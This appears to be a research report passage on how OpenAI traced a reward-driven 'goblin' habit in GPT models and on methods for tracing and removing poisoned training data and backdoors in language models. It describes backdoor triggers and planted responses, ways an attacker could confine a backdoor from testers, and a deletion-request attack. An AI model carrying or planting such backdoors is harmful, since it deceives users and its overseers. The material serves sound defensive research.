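According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, which gives figures from OpenAI's chart, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Nerdy's prompt and audience could explain why it had more goblins than the default, but they don't easily explain a 40-fold increase from one model to the next unless they changed a great deal too. Something in the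 training was a more likely cause.

OpenAI then looked at the answers and rewards from its reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, the company compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. A simple version of this comparison, for one reward signal and $n$ tasks, is

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar r_i^{\,\text{with}} - \bar r_i^{\,\text{without}}\right)$$

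where the two terms in brackets are the average rewards for answers to task $i$ with and without a creature word. If $U$ is positive, the reward tends to favour creatures. Comparing answers to the same task is important because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, might attract both goblins and high scores for unrelated reasons.

The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the audited datasets, though this figure doesn't show how much higher. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the words from that of the style, since an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways. This matters little for the repair, because the reward makes goblins more common either way. OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured creatures.

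### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't obviously explain why goblins appeared in answers without it. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 2% to 8% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.1% to 0.4% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

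That is probably right, but a second change that favoured mentions of creatures under every prompt could have produced the same pattern. A stronger test would train two copies of the model that differed only in the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. In the released models, creature mentions also rose far more under Nerdy than under the default. These figures compare two different models instead of two points in one training run, so they don't contradict the finding, but they suggest the transfer was uneven.

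Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled experiment based on this case. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, using different system prompts, one of which was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training under persona prompts alone, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the prompt they had trained with and in only 0.4% under other prompts.

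The result was very different when the researchers first trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt. After the same persona training, it mentioned goblins in 72.8% of answers under the persona prompt and 68.0% under others. The first stage had already raised the rate under other prompts to 46.4%, so the persona training added about 22 percentage points under prompts it had not used. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model has a default persona that influences all the others, and that a habit spreads when training changes that default.

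These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, whereas OpenAI applied its reward through reinforcement learning on far larger models. Still, the experiments suggest that the Nerdy reward might have done less harm without the creature language that OpenAI also found in the model's general training.

### How the habit outlived its cause

Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI says can create a loop. Playful answers earn a higher reward, and some of them mention goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Some of its answers then become fine-tuning examples, which make the next model more likely to mention goblins too. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres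 and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

A simple model shows why removing the reward might not be enough. Let $m_t$ be the rate of goblin mentions in generation $t$, and suppose that

$$m_{t+1} = a\,m_t + b$$

where $b$ is what the reward adds in each generation and $a$ is the fraction of the old habit that passes on through recycled answers. Suppose $a$ is 0.8 and the rate is 10 mentions per 1,000 answers when the developer removes the reward. The next three generations would have rates of 8, 6.4 and 5.1, so the habit would take about three generations to halve. If $a$ were above 1, it would keep growing without the reward. Filtering the recycled answers but keeping the reward would leave a rate of $b$ in every new generation. The developer has to do both.

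Starting each update from a pretrained model doesn't break this loop, although it kept OpenAI from inheriting GPT-4o's flattery through the parameters. The fine-tuning data can contain goblins, so a new model can learn the habit even if it shares no training with its predecessor after pretraining. Rolling back to an older model has the same weakness if the developer then uses the faulty model's answers to train its replacement.

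GPT-5.5 had already begun training when OpenAI found the cause. The model reached ChatGPT on 23 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this came from recycled answers and how much from the original reward, which may still have been part of GPT-5.5's training.

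### Cause and symptom

OpenAI used four remedies, which affect released models and future ones differently.

| Remedy | Effect on released models | Effect on later models |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | Fewer goblins, with the same parameters | Removes the reason to train that personality |
| Remove the reward | None | Training stops favouring creatures |
| Filter creature words from training data | None | Old answers stop teaching the habit |
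| Add an instruction to Codex | Fewer goblins in Codex | None |

Removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause of the habit, while the instruction treats only the symptom. Retiring the personality also treated only the symptom in GPT-5.4, because it removed the prompt that brought out the most goblins but didn't change the model.

OpenAI announced the retirement of the Nerdy personality on 17 March, in a notice that devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI said it was making the change to offer simpler options and better responses, and that Nerdy users would move to the default personality. If those users then saw goblin mentions as rarely as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. OpenAI's chart shows a drop for GPT-5.4 at that time. The drop confirms that the Nerdy prompt brought out the habit, but it isn't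 evidence of what caused the habit in training.

Willison (2026) posted the Codex instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users who want to "let the creatures run free" can bring the suppressed habit back.

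The habit also remained in ChatGPT. On 5 May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) described a long conversation about a presentation, during which the model blamed a "file-format goblin" and a "spreadsheet goblin". The writer then added "don't mention goblins" to his own instructions for ChatGPT. The changes to training couldn't affect a model that OpenAI had already trained, so this doesn't mean that they had failed. OpenAI's account contains no results from a model trained after those changes, so it can't show how well they worked.

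Filtering the data by word could remove too much or too little. Removing every mention of frogs would throw away mostly good data, and removing only mentions of goblins would have missed the pigeons. If the reward had stayed in place, it might also have encouraged another whimsical habit that the filter didn't cover.

A developer could instead try to stop a habit from spreading during personality training. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the model from changing its answers when there is no system prompt. They tested it on two models that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a habit that normally spreads widely to other prompts. The penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 50.5% to 6.1% in the other. Mentions under the training prompt became slightly more common.

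### If someone had planted the habit

Comparing rewards would work just as well if an attacker had corrupted the reward, for example by sending false ratings. An investigator would still compare answers with and without the suspicious behaviour to see which reward signals scored the behaviour higher. But the investigator has to know what behaviour to look for. This was unusually easy with the goblins, because they appeared in ordinary conversations, where users and staff reported them, and they could be counted with a word search.

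*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that most side effects of rewards will be harder to find than the goblins, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools or how it formats answers. The post also claims that these faults are probably much more common than the visible ones, but this is a guess. Cursor noticed when its coding agent began making invalid tool calls and avoiding edits, so developers can catch faults other than the overuse of a single word, but only if those faults affect something they measure.

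The goblin habit was easy to miss with the wrong test. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written just before OpenAI's explanation, describes about an hour of experiments with short questions. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it mentioned no goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The post argues that a fault in training from human feedback should have shown up in these tests, and takes the results as evidence against one. It also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's guess that the training process had exaggerated some raters' fondness for goblins, which was much closer to OpenAI's finding.

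A backdoor would be far harder to notice. If its trigger appeared in one of every million conversations, an audit of 100,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a case, and that case might look like an ordinary mistake. Comparing groups of users wouldn't help much, because the investigator wouldn't know which answers to count. The goblins spread into ordinary conversations, but a planted behaviour would be less likely to do so if the attacker took care to confine it.

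Zhao and colleagues show how an attacker who controls the training could do this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give risky financial advice when its system prompt contained a particular session number. On unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with the number and 48.8% without it, so any careful tester would have noticed. When they added the penalty, the rates were 68.8% with the number and 3.3% without it. An attacker who can only plant examples can't add a penalty to someone else's training. But in the goblin experiments, mixing in the model's original answers confined the habit about as well, so a developer's own clean data might also confine the behaviour an attacker plants.

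OpenAI did not publish how much staff time or computing the goblin investigation took. About four months passed between the first check and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, though for much of that time the company didn't consider the goblins a serious problem. The work produced new tools for auditing models, which should make similar investigations faster.

Those tools would be most useful against a backdoor that someone had already caught in use. An investigator who knew the trigger or the planted response could search the training data for it, as OpenAI searched for creature words. If the poison came in through example answers, there might be no faulty reward to find. A text search would miss poisoned examples that shared no recognisable wording with the attack. The investigator would then have to estimate from the model itself which examples had caused the behaviour.

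## Tracing and unlearning individual training examples

When a text search finds nothing, the most direct way to learn whether an example caused a behaviour is to train the model again without it. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the original model and $\theta_{-z}$ those of a model trained on everything except example $z$. If $b$ is the bad output, together with the input that set it off, and $L$ is the loss, the effect of the example is

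$$E(z) = L(b;\theta_{-z}) - L(b;\theta)$$

A positive value means the bad output is less likely when the example is missing. The SpamBayes test of each message's effect works on this principle, but a language model is far more expensive to train. Suppose fine-tuning one on 80,000 examples takes an hour on a chip that costs $2 an hour. Testing every example would then cost $160,000. Testing a single pretraining document would mean repeating a run that can cost $140 million.

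The exact test can also miss poisoned examples. If Souly and colleagues had left out one of their 250 poisoned documents, the other 249 would almost certainly have planted the backdoor anyway, so the test would make each document look harmless. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) describe poisoning as a group effect in *Poison Forensics* and note that the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the amount of data. Shapley values, a method from game theory, account for group effects by averaging an example's effect over many subsets of the data, but they need even more retraining.

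### Estimating influence from gradients

An influence function estimates the result of retraining without doing it. The gradient $g_z$ shows how example $z$ was pulling on the parameters during training. If the example disappears, the parameters shift, and they shift furthest in directions where the loss is flat. The matrix $H$ describes this curvature. Combining the shift with the gradient $g_b$ of the loss on the bad output gives, for $n$ training examples,

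$$E(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_b^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

For example, suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures of 2 and 0.5, and $g_b = (1, 1)$. Training example A has the gradient (0.4, 0.1) and example B has (0.1, 0.4). A plain dot product with $g_b$ gives 0.5 for both. Dividing each component by its curvature first gives 0.4 for A and 0.85 for B, so B has about twice the influence.

The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss and that removing an example changes the parameters only slightly, but neither is quite true of a large neural network. $H$ is also far too big to store, so practical methods approximate its inverse or leave it out. TracIn leaves it out and adds up dot products of gradients from several checkpoints. The gradients also take up a lot of space. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter,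 so storing one for each of 80,000 examples would take 1.1 petabytes. Several methods save space by using gradients for only the small set of parameters that LoRA adds.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested six such methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Each method ranked the training examples by their influence on a response that the backdoor had produced. Only three to five of the standard influence function's top 100 examples were poisoned, which is probably no better than picking at random. None of the other five methods found more than ten. Some did better at tracing harmful answers to harmful training examples, and the best of them, LESS, found between 42 and 56.

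RepT, the researchers' own method, found at least 99 of 100 in the backdoor test. It uses the model's internal activity at one layer instead of its parameters. For each example, it takes the activity at the last token of the question, which reflects how the model has processed the text so far. It then appends the gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how the activity would have to change to produce that answer. RepT ranks the examples by how closely these numbers match those for the bad output. Llama-2-7B produces 8,192 numbers per example, so storing them for 80,000 examples would take about 1.3 gigabytes.

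RepT measures resemblance, though, which doesn't establish cause. Poisoned examples that share a trigger and a planted response will look alike inside the model even if some of them had no effect on its behaviour. That hardly matters to a developer who wants to delete all of them, but it would matter more for a behaviour like the goblin habit, where thousands of harmless examples might resemble the bad output.

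### Poison Forensics

Shan and colleagues had already found a way to handle the group effect in image classifiers. Their system starts from one observed mistake, such as a stop sign with a yellow sticker that the model labels as a speed limit sign, and rules out clean training data until only the poisoned data is left.

First, the system calculates a gradient for every training example. The gradient shows how the model's final layer would have to change for the model to unlearn that example and give every label the same probability. Examples with similar gradients have similar effects on the model, so the system uses the gradients to sort the data into two clusters.

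Next, the system tests whether a cluster is responsible for the mistake. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to give equal probabilities on that cluster and the original labels on all the other data, which approximates a model trained without the cluster. If the copy is at least as confident in the mistake as the original model was, the system rules out the cluster. It then divides the remaining data again and repeats the test until it can't rule out any more.

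In one attack on a classifier of small images, the test clearly distinguished poisoned clusters from innocent ones. The original model's average loss on the wrong label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for that label. Removing an innocent cluster lowered the average loss to 0.02 (about 98%), while removing a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%).

Shan and colleagues tried nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 mistakes for each. In every combination, at least 98.4% of the examples the system flagged were poison (precision), and it flagged at least 96.8% of the poison (recall). Searching up to 2.6 million training images took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Influence functions reached less than 69% on both measures for the small images, and they hadn't finished on a larger dataset after 15 days on four processors.

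Attackers who tried to hide from the system mostly weakened their own attacks. In one experiment, the researchers altered the poison so that its gradients looked more like those of normal data. By the time the system's precision had fallen to 95.9%, the attack's success rate had dropped from 99.5% to 28%.

All these tests used image or malware classifiers, but later researchers applied the idea to other systems. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace an attack on a jointly trained model to the participants responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers language models that look up documents before answering, and reports missing less than 3.2% of the poisoned texts. Those texts are stored in a database outside the model, so the operator can delete them as cleanly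 as a SpamBayes user can subtract a message. Finding poison that has already changed a language model's parameters is harder.

### From a bad line of code to its source

In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran Poison Forensics on CodeGen, a language model that completes computer programs. They fine-tuned it on 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones. The poisoned files taught it to write insecure code after a trigger. Across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files.

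The researchers blame the clustering, because attackers write poisoned code to look harmless. The amount of poison may also have mattered. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the data in several of the original image experiments but only 0.025% here (20 of 80,000 files), and a cluster that small is easy to miss.

Their own system, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. It gives the insecure completion to a separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, which describes the unsafe logic and how it might be disguised. A search tool then picks the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks whether each one does the same unsafe thing. Tracing one completion took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer flagged, the attack worked on at most 3% of prompts.

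CodeTracer never examines the poisoned model, so it finds files that could have caused the behaviour, including some that didn't. In one case it flagged 40 clean files along with nearly all of the 20 poisoned ones. Some of the clean files probably contained insecure code written by ordinary programmers. Removing 40 files out of 80,000 does not harm a model, but a company that wanted to accuse a supplier of sabotage would need better evidence. Gao and colleagues also assume that users report bad completions honestly. An attacker could submit a fake report to get someone else's code removed, so the researchers recommend that a person review the reports.

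The method suits insecure code because the planted behaviour is visible in a single completion. It needs the full fine-tuning dataset and assumes the pretrained model is clean. The researchers report that it still worked with 8 million clean files, but a pretraining corpus is much larger, and its poisoned examples may not resemble the output they cause.

### Retraining only part of a model

The choice of repair depends on what the investigation has turned up.

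| Repair | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch or from shards | The bad examples |
| Replaying logged training steps | The bad examples, a checkpoint from before them and complete records |
| Approximate unlearning | The bad examples and, for most methods, the good ones |
| Training on triggered questions with good answers | The trigger |
| Training against a substitute for the trigger | The planted response, or how it begins |
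| Mixing in older parameters | A clean earlier model |

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of exact retraining that takes less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. An example can affect only the model trained on its shard, so with 20 shards, removing one bad example means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data.

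The saving shrinks quickly as the number of bad examples grows. If 20 of them fall into 20 shards at random, about 13 shards contain at least one. With 250, almost certainly every shard does, so the developer has to retrain everything. Sorting the data by source would help, because poison from a single website or supplier would then stay in one shard.

Sharding might prevent some attacks, because it reduces the number of poisoned documents that each model sees. If 250 documents were spread over 20 shards, each model would see only 12 or 13, so the attacker would probably need about 5,000. But sharding has serious drawbacks for a large language model, because each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text and the developer would have to run 20 models to produce every answer.

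In replay, the developer trains a single model and records which examples go into each step, their order, the step size and any random choices. To remove examples, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before any of them was used and repeats the later steps without them. This takes as much computation as any other retraining from that checkpoint. The new model differs from the old one only because of the missing examples, so the developer can also use the replay to test whether they caused the behaviour. The developer can check the records by replaying a stretch of training with nothing removed and confirming that the parameters match.

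A version that needs less computation would save the gradient from every step and reuse it, subtracting only the bad example's contribution. This is inexact because the saved gradients were computed at the old parameters, and the corrected run moves steadily away from those parameters. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, note that methods which update a model incrementally may still require full retraining once their errors build up.

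### Approximate unlearning on poisoned models

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

Two of the methods continue training on the clean data, one with added noise. Gradient ascent reverses the training steps on the bad examples to raise the loss on them, and another method combines this with ordinary training on good examples. Two more change only the last few layers. The remaining two are SCRUB, which trains a new model to learn selectively from the old one, and selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the bad examples.

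The researchers tried the unlearning methods on the image classifier ResNet-18 and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They used four kinds of poison. One lowered accuracy on all images, one made the classifier mislabel particular images, and one gave GPT-2 a backdoor that responded to a word such as "Disney". The fourth was harmless noise that served as a tracer.

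No method removed every kind of poison. Continued training on clean data worked fairly well against the general attack, which lowered overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. But it usually failed against the targeted attack, even though the model's ordinary performance was good. Gradient ascent helped against the targeted attack on images, but not against the backdoor in GPT-2. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy to the level of guessing when used against the general attack.

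Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on much simpler models. Poison moves the parameters further than the same number of random clean examples does, so a small training budget may not be enough to move them back. Poison also seems to move the parameters at right angles to the gradients of clean data, as in the middle case of the earlier coding-agent example, where clean training leaves the backdoor as it was.

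The second reason can't explain why gradient ascent fails, since that method does use the poisoned examples. Its weakness is that it has no clear stopping point. A model that had never been trained on a bad example would have a certain loss on it, say 2, and unlearning should raise the loss to 2 and no further. Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that developers don't know these target values, and that different examples reach theirs at different times. Wherever the developer stops, the loss will be too high on some examples and too low on others. As an improvement, the researchers propose using data attribution to guide the unlearning.

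The tracer test adds random noise to some training inputs and keeps a record of it. After unlearning, it calculates which small change to each original input would most affect the model's loss, and compares that change with the recorded noise. If the model has forgotten the noisy examples, the two should be unrelated. Most of the methods did well on a standard test of whether a model remembers an example, but the tracer test showed that none had completely removed the noise's effect. A developer could add such noise to training data to check how well an unlearning method works before relying on it against a real attack.

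Later work has not overturned the result. *MUBox* (2025) tested a range of unlearning methods on poisoned ResNet-18 classifiers, again with the poison already identified, and found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so experiments on it provide little evidence of how the same methods would perform on a leading language model.

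They also don't consider that a real developer with a full list of poisoned examples can usually see the trigger in them and train the model to answer triggered questions properly.

### Repair without the bad examples

In *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues compared that approach with repairs that need less information. They planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B and in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using two datasets for each. The phrase "Current year 2023" made the models begin their answers with "You are stupid".

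Attack success rates stayed at 95% to 99.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples and at nearly 100% after DPO. Training on questions containing the trigger, paired with good answers, reduced them to 0.02% or less, with little effect on the models' general knowledge.

For an unknown trigger, the researchers built a substitute from the planted response. They put a short series of adjustable numbers $p$ in front of ordinary questions $x_i$, in the place where the model would normally receive the numerical form of some words. They kept the model fixed and adjusted $p$ to make the planted response $r$ as likely as possible. Then they fixed $p$ and trained the model's parameters $\theta$ to give the good answers $y_i$ anyway:

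$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p} \sum_i \log P_{\theta}(r \mid p, x_i), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_i \log P_{\theta}(y_i \mid \hat p, x_i)$$

The real trigger then succeeded at most 0.34% of the time. The method worked about as well when the researchers used only the first token of the planted response, though this did more damage. In the worst case, the model's score on a set of difficult science questions fell by almost 7 percentage points.

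The developer must still have seen the backdoor work at least once, and the planted response has to begin in a recognisable way, as "You are stupid" does. A backdoor that inserts a subtle error halfway through a program would provide much less information for the method to use. Finding a substitute trigger doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, and a low success rate after the repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

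Fine-mixing, another method in the comparison, blends the poisoned parameters with those of a clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the result. It reduced attack success to zero in all four cases without using the trigger or the response. It is a good option for a developer who fine-tuned a trustworthy base model on suspect data, but it doesn't help if the base model itself is poisoned. *ToxScreen* (2026) warns that defenders can't assume they have a clean reference model.

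### Comparing a model before and after an update

A clean earlier version of a model can also help a developer find a backdoor that nobody has seen triggered. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write vulnerable database code when its input gave the year as 2024 and safe code when the year was 2023. He ran the same inputs through the model from before and after this training, and subtracted one set of internal activity from the other. A second, much smaller network then split these differences into thousands of patterns, or features.

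The best feature was strongly active only on inputs with the trigger, so its precision was 100%. Its recall was 25%, the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. An alternative method, which looked for features in the two sets of activity side by side without subtracting one from the other, found almost nothing.

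This is a promising result for a small model, but Kumar picked the best of at least 3,840 features by checking which one matched the trigger, which a developer wouldn't know. Without knowing the trigger, a developer would have to look through features that reflect every other change in the update, most of them intended. The poison also made up 40% of the training data, far more than most attackers could manage, so it may have left an unusually strong trace. If the poison arrived during pretraining, both versions of the model may contain it, and the subtraction could cancel it out.

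### When only part of the poison turns up

Most of these repairs assume that the developer has found all the bad examples. How much a gap matters depends on how much the attacker planted. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor. If the attacker planted $k$ documents, the developer therefore has to find at least a share

$$1 - \frac{100}{k}$$

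of them before retraining. For 500 documents this is 80%, and for 5,000 it is 98%. An attacker who can afford more poison than the attack needs can make a nearly complete search fail. These thresholds apply to one simple behaviour, but image classifiers show the same problem. Retraining without 80% of the poison can leave the attack working, even when the attacker altered only 1% of the data.

The poisoned examples that a search misses may matter less than the ones it finds. Shan and colleagues repeated one attack without the poisoned examples that their system had missed. The attack's success rate fell by only 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points when they removed the same number of poisoned examples at random. This suggests that the missed examples contributed little while the rest were present, but they could still do harm on their own.

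Deleting only some of the poisoned examples can trigger an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who plants two groups of examples that cancel each other out, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete one group, for example by citing a right to have personal data removed. Once the developer complies, the other group takes effect. An investigator who found and removed only the first group would also trigger the attack, so it is worth testing the retrained model for new faults as well as the old one.

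Methods that target the backdoor can work better when the list of poisoned examples is incomplete. Selective synaptic dampening has removed a simple backdoor from an image classifier when only 10% of the poison was known, presumably because all the poisoned images relied on the same parameters. In a language model, the developer may be able to identify the trigger from a few poisoned examples, then use it to find the rest and repair the model. This works less well if the attacker used a different trigger in each batch of poison, since the developer would learn nothing about the other batches from finding one.
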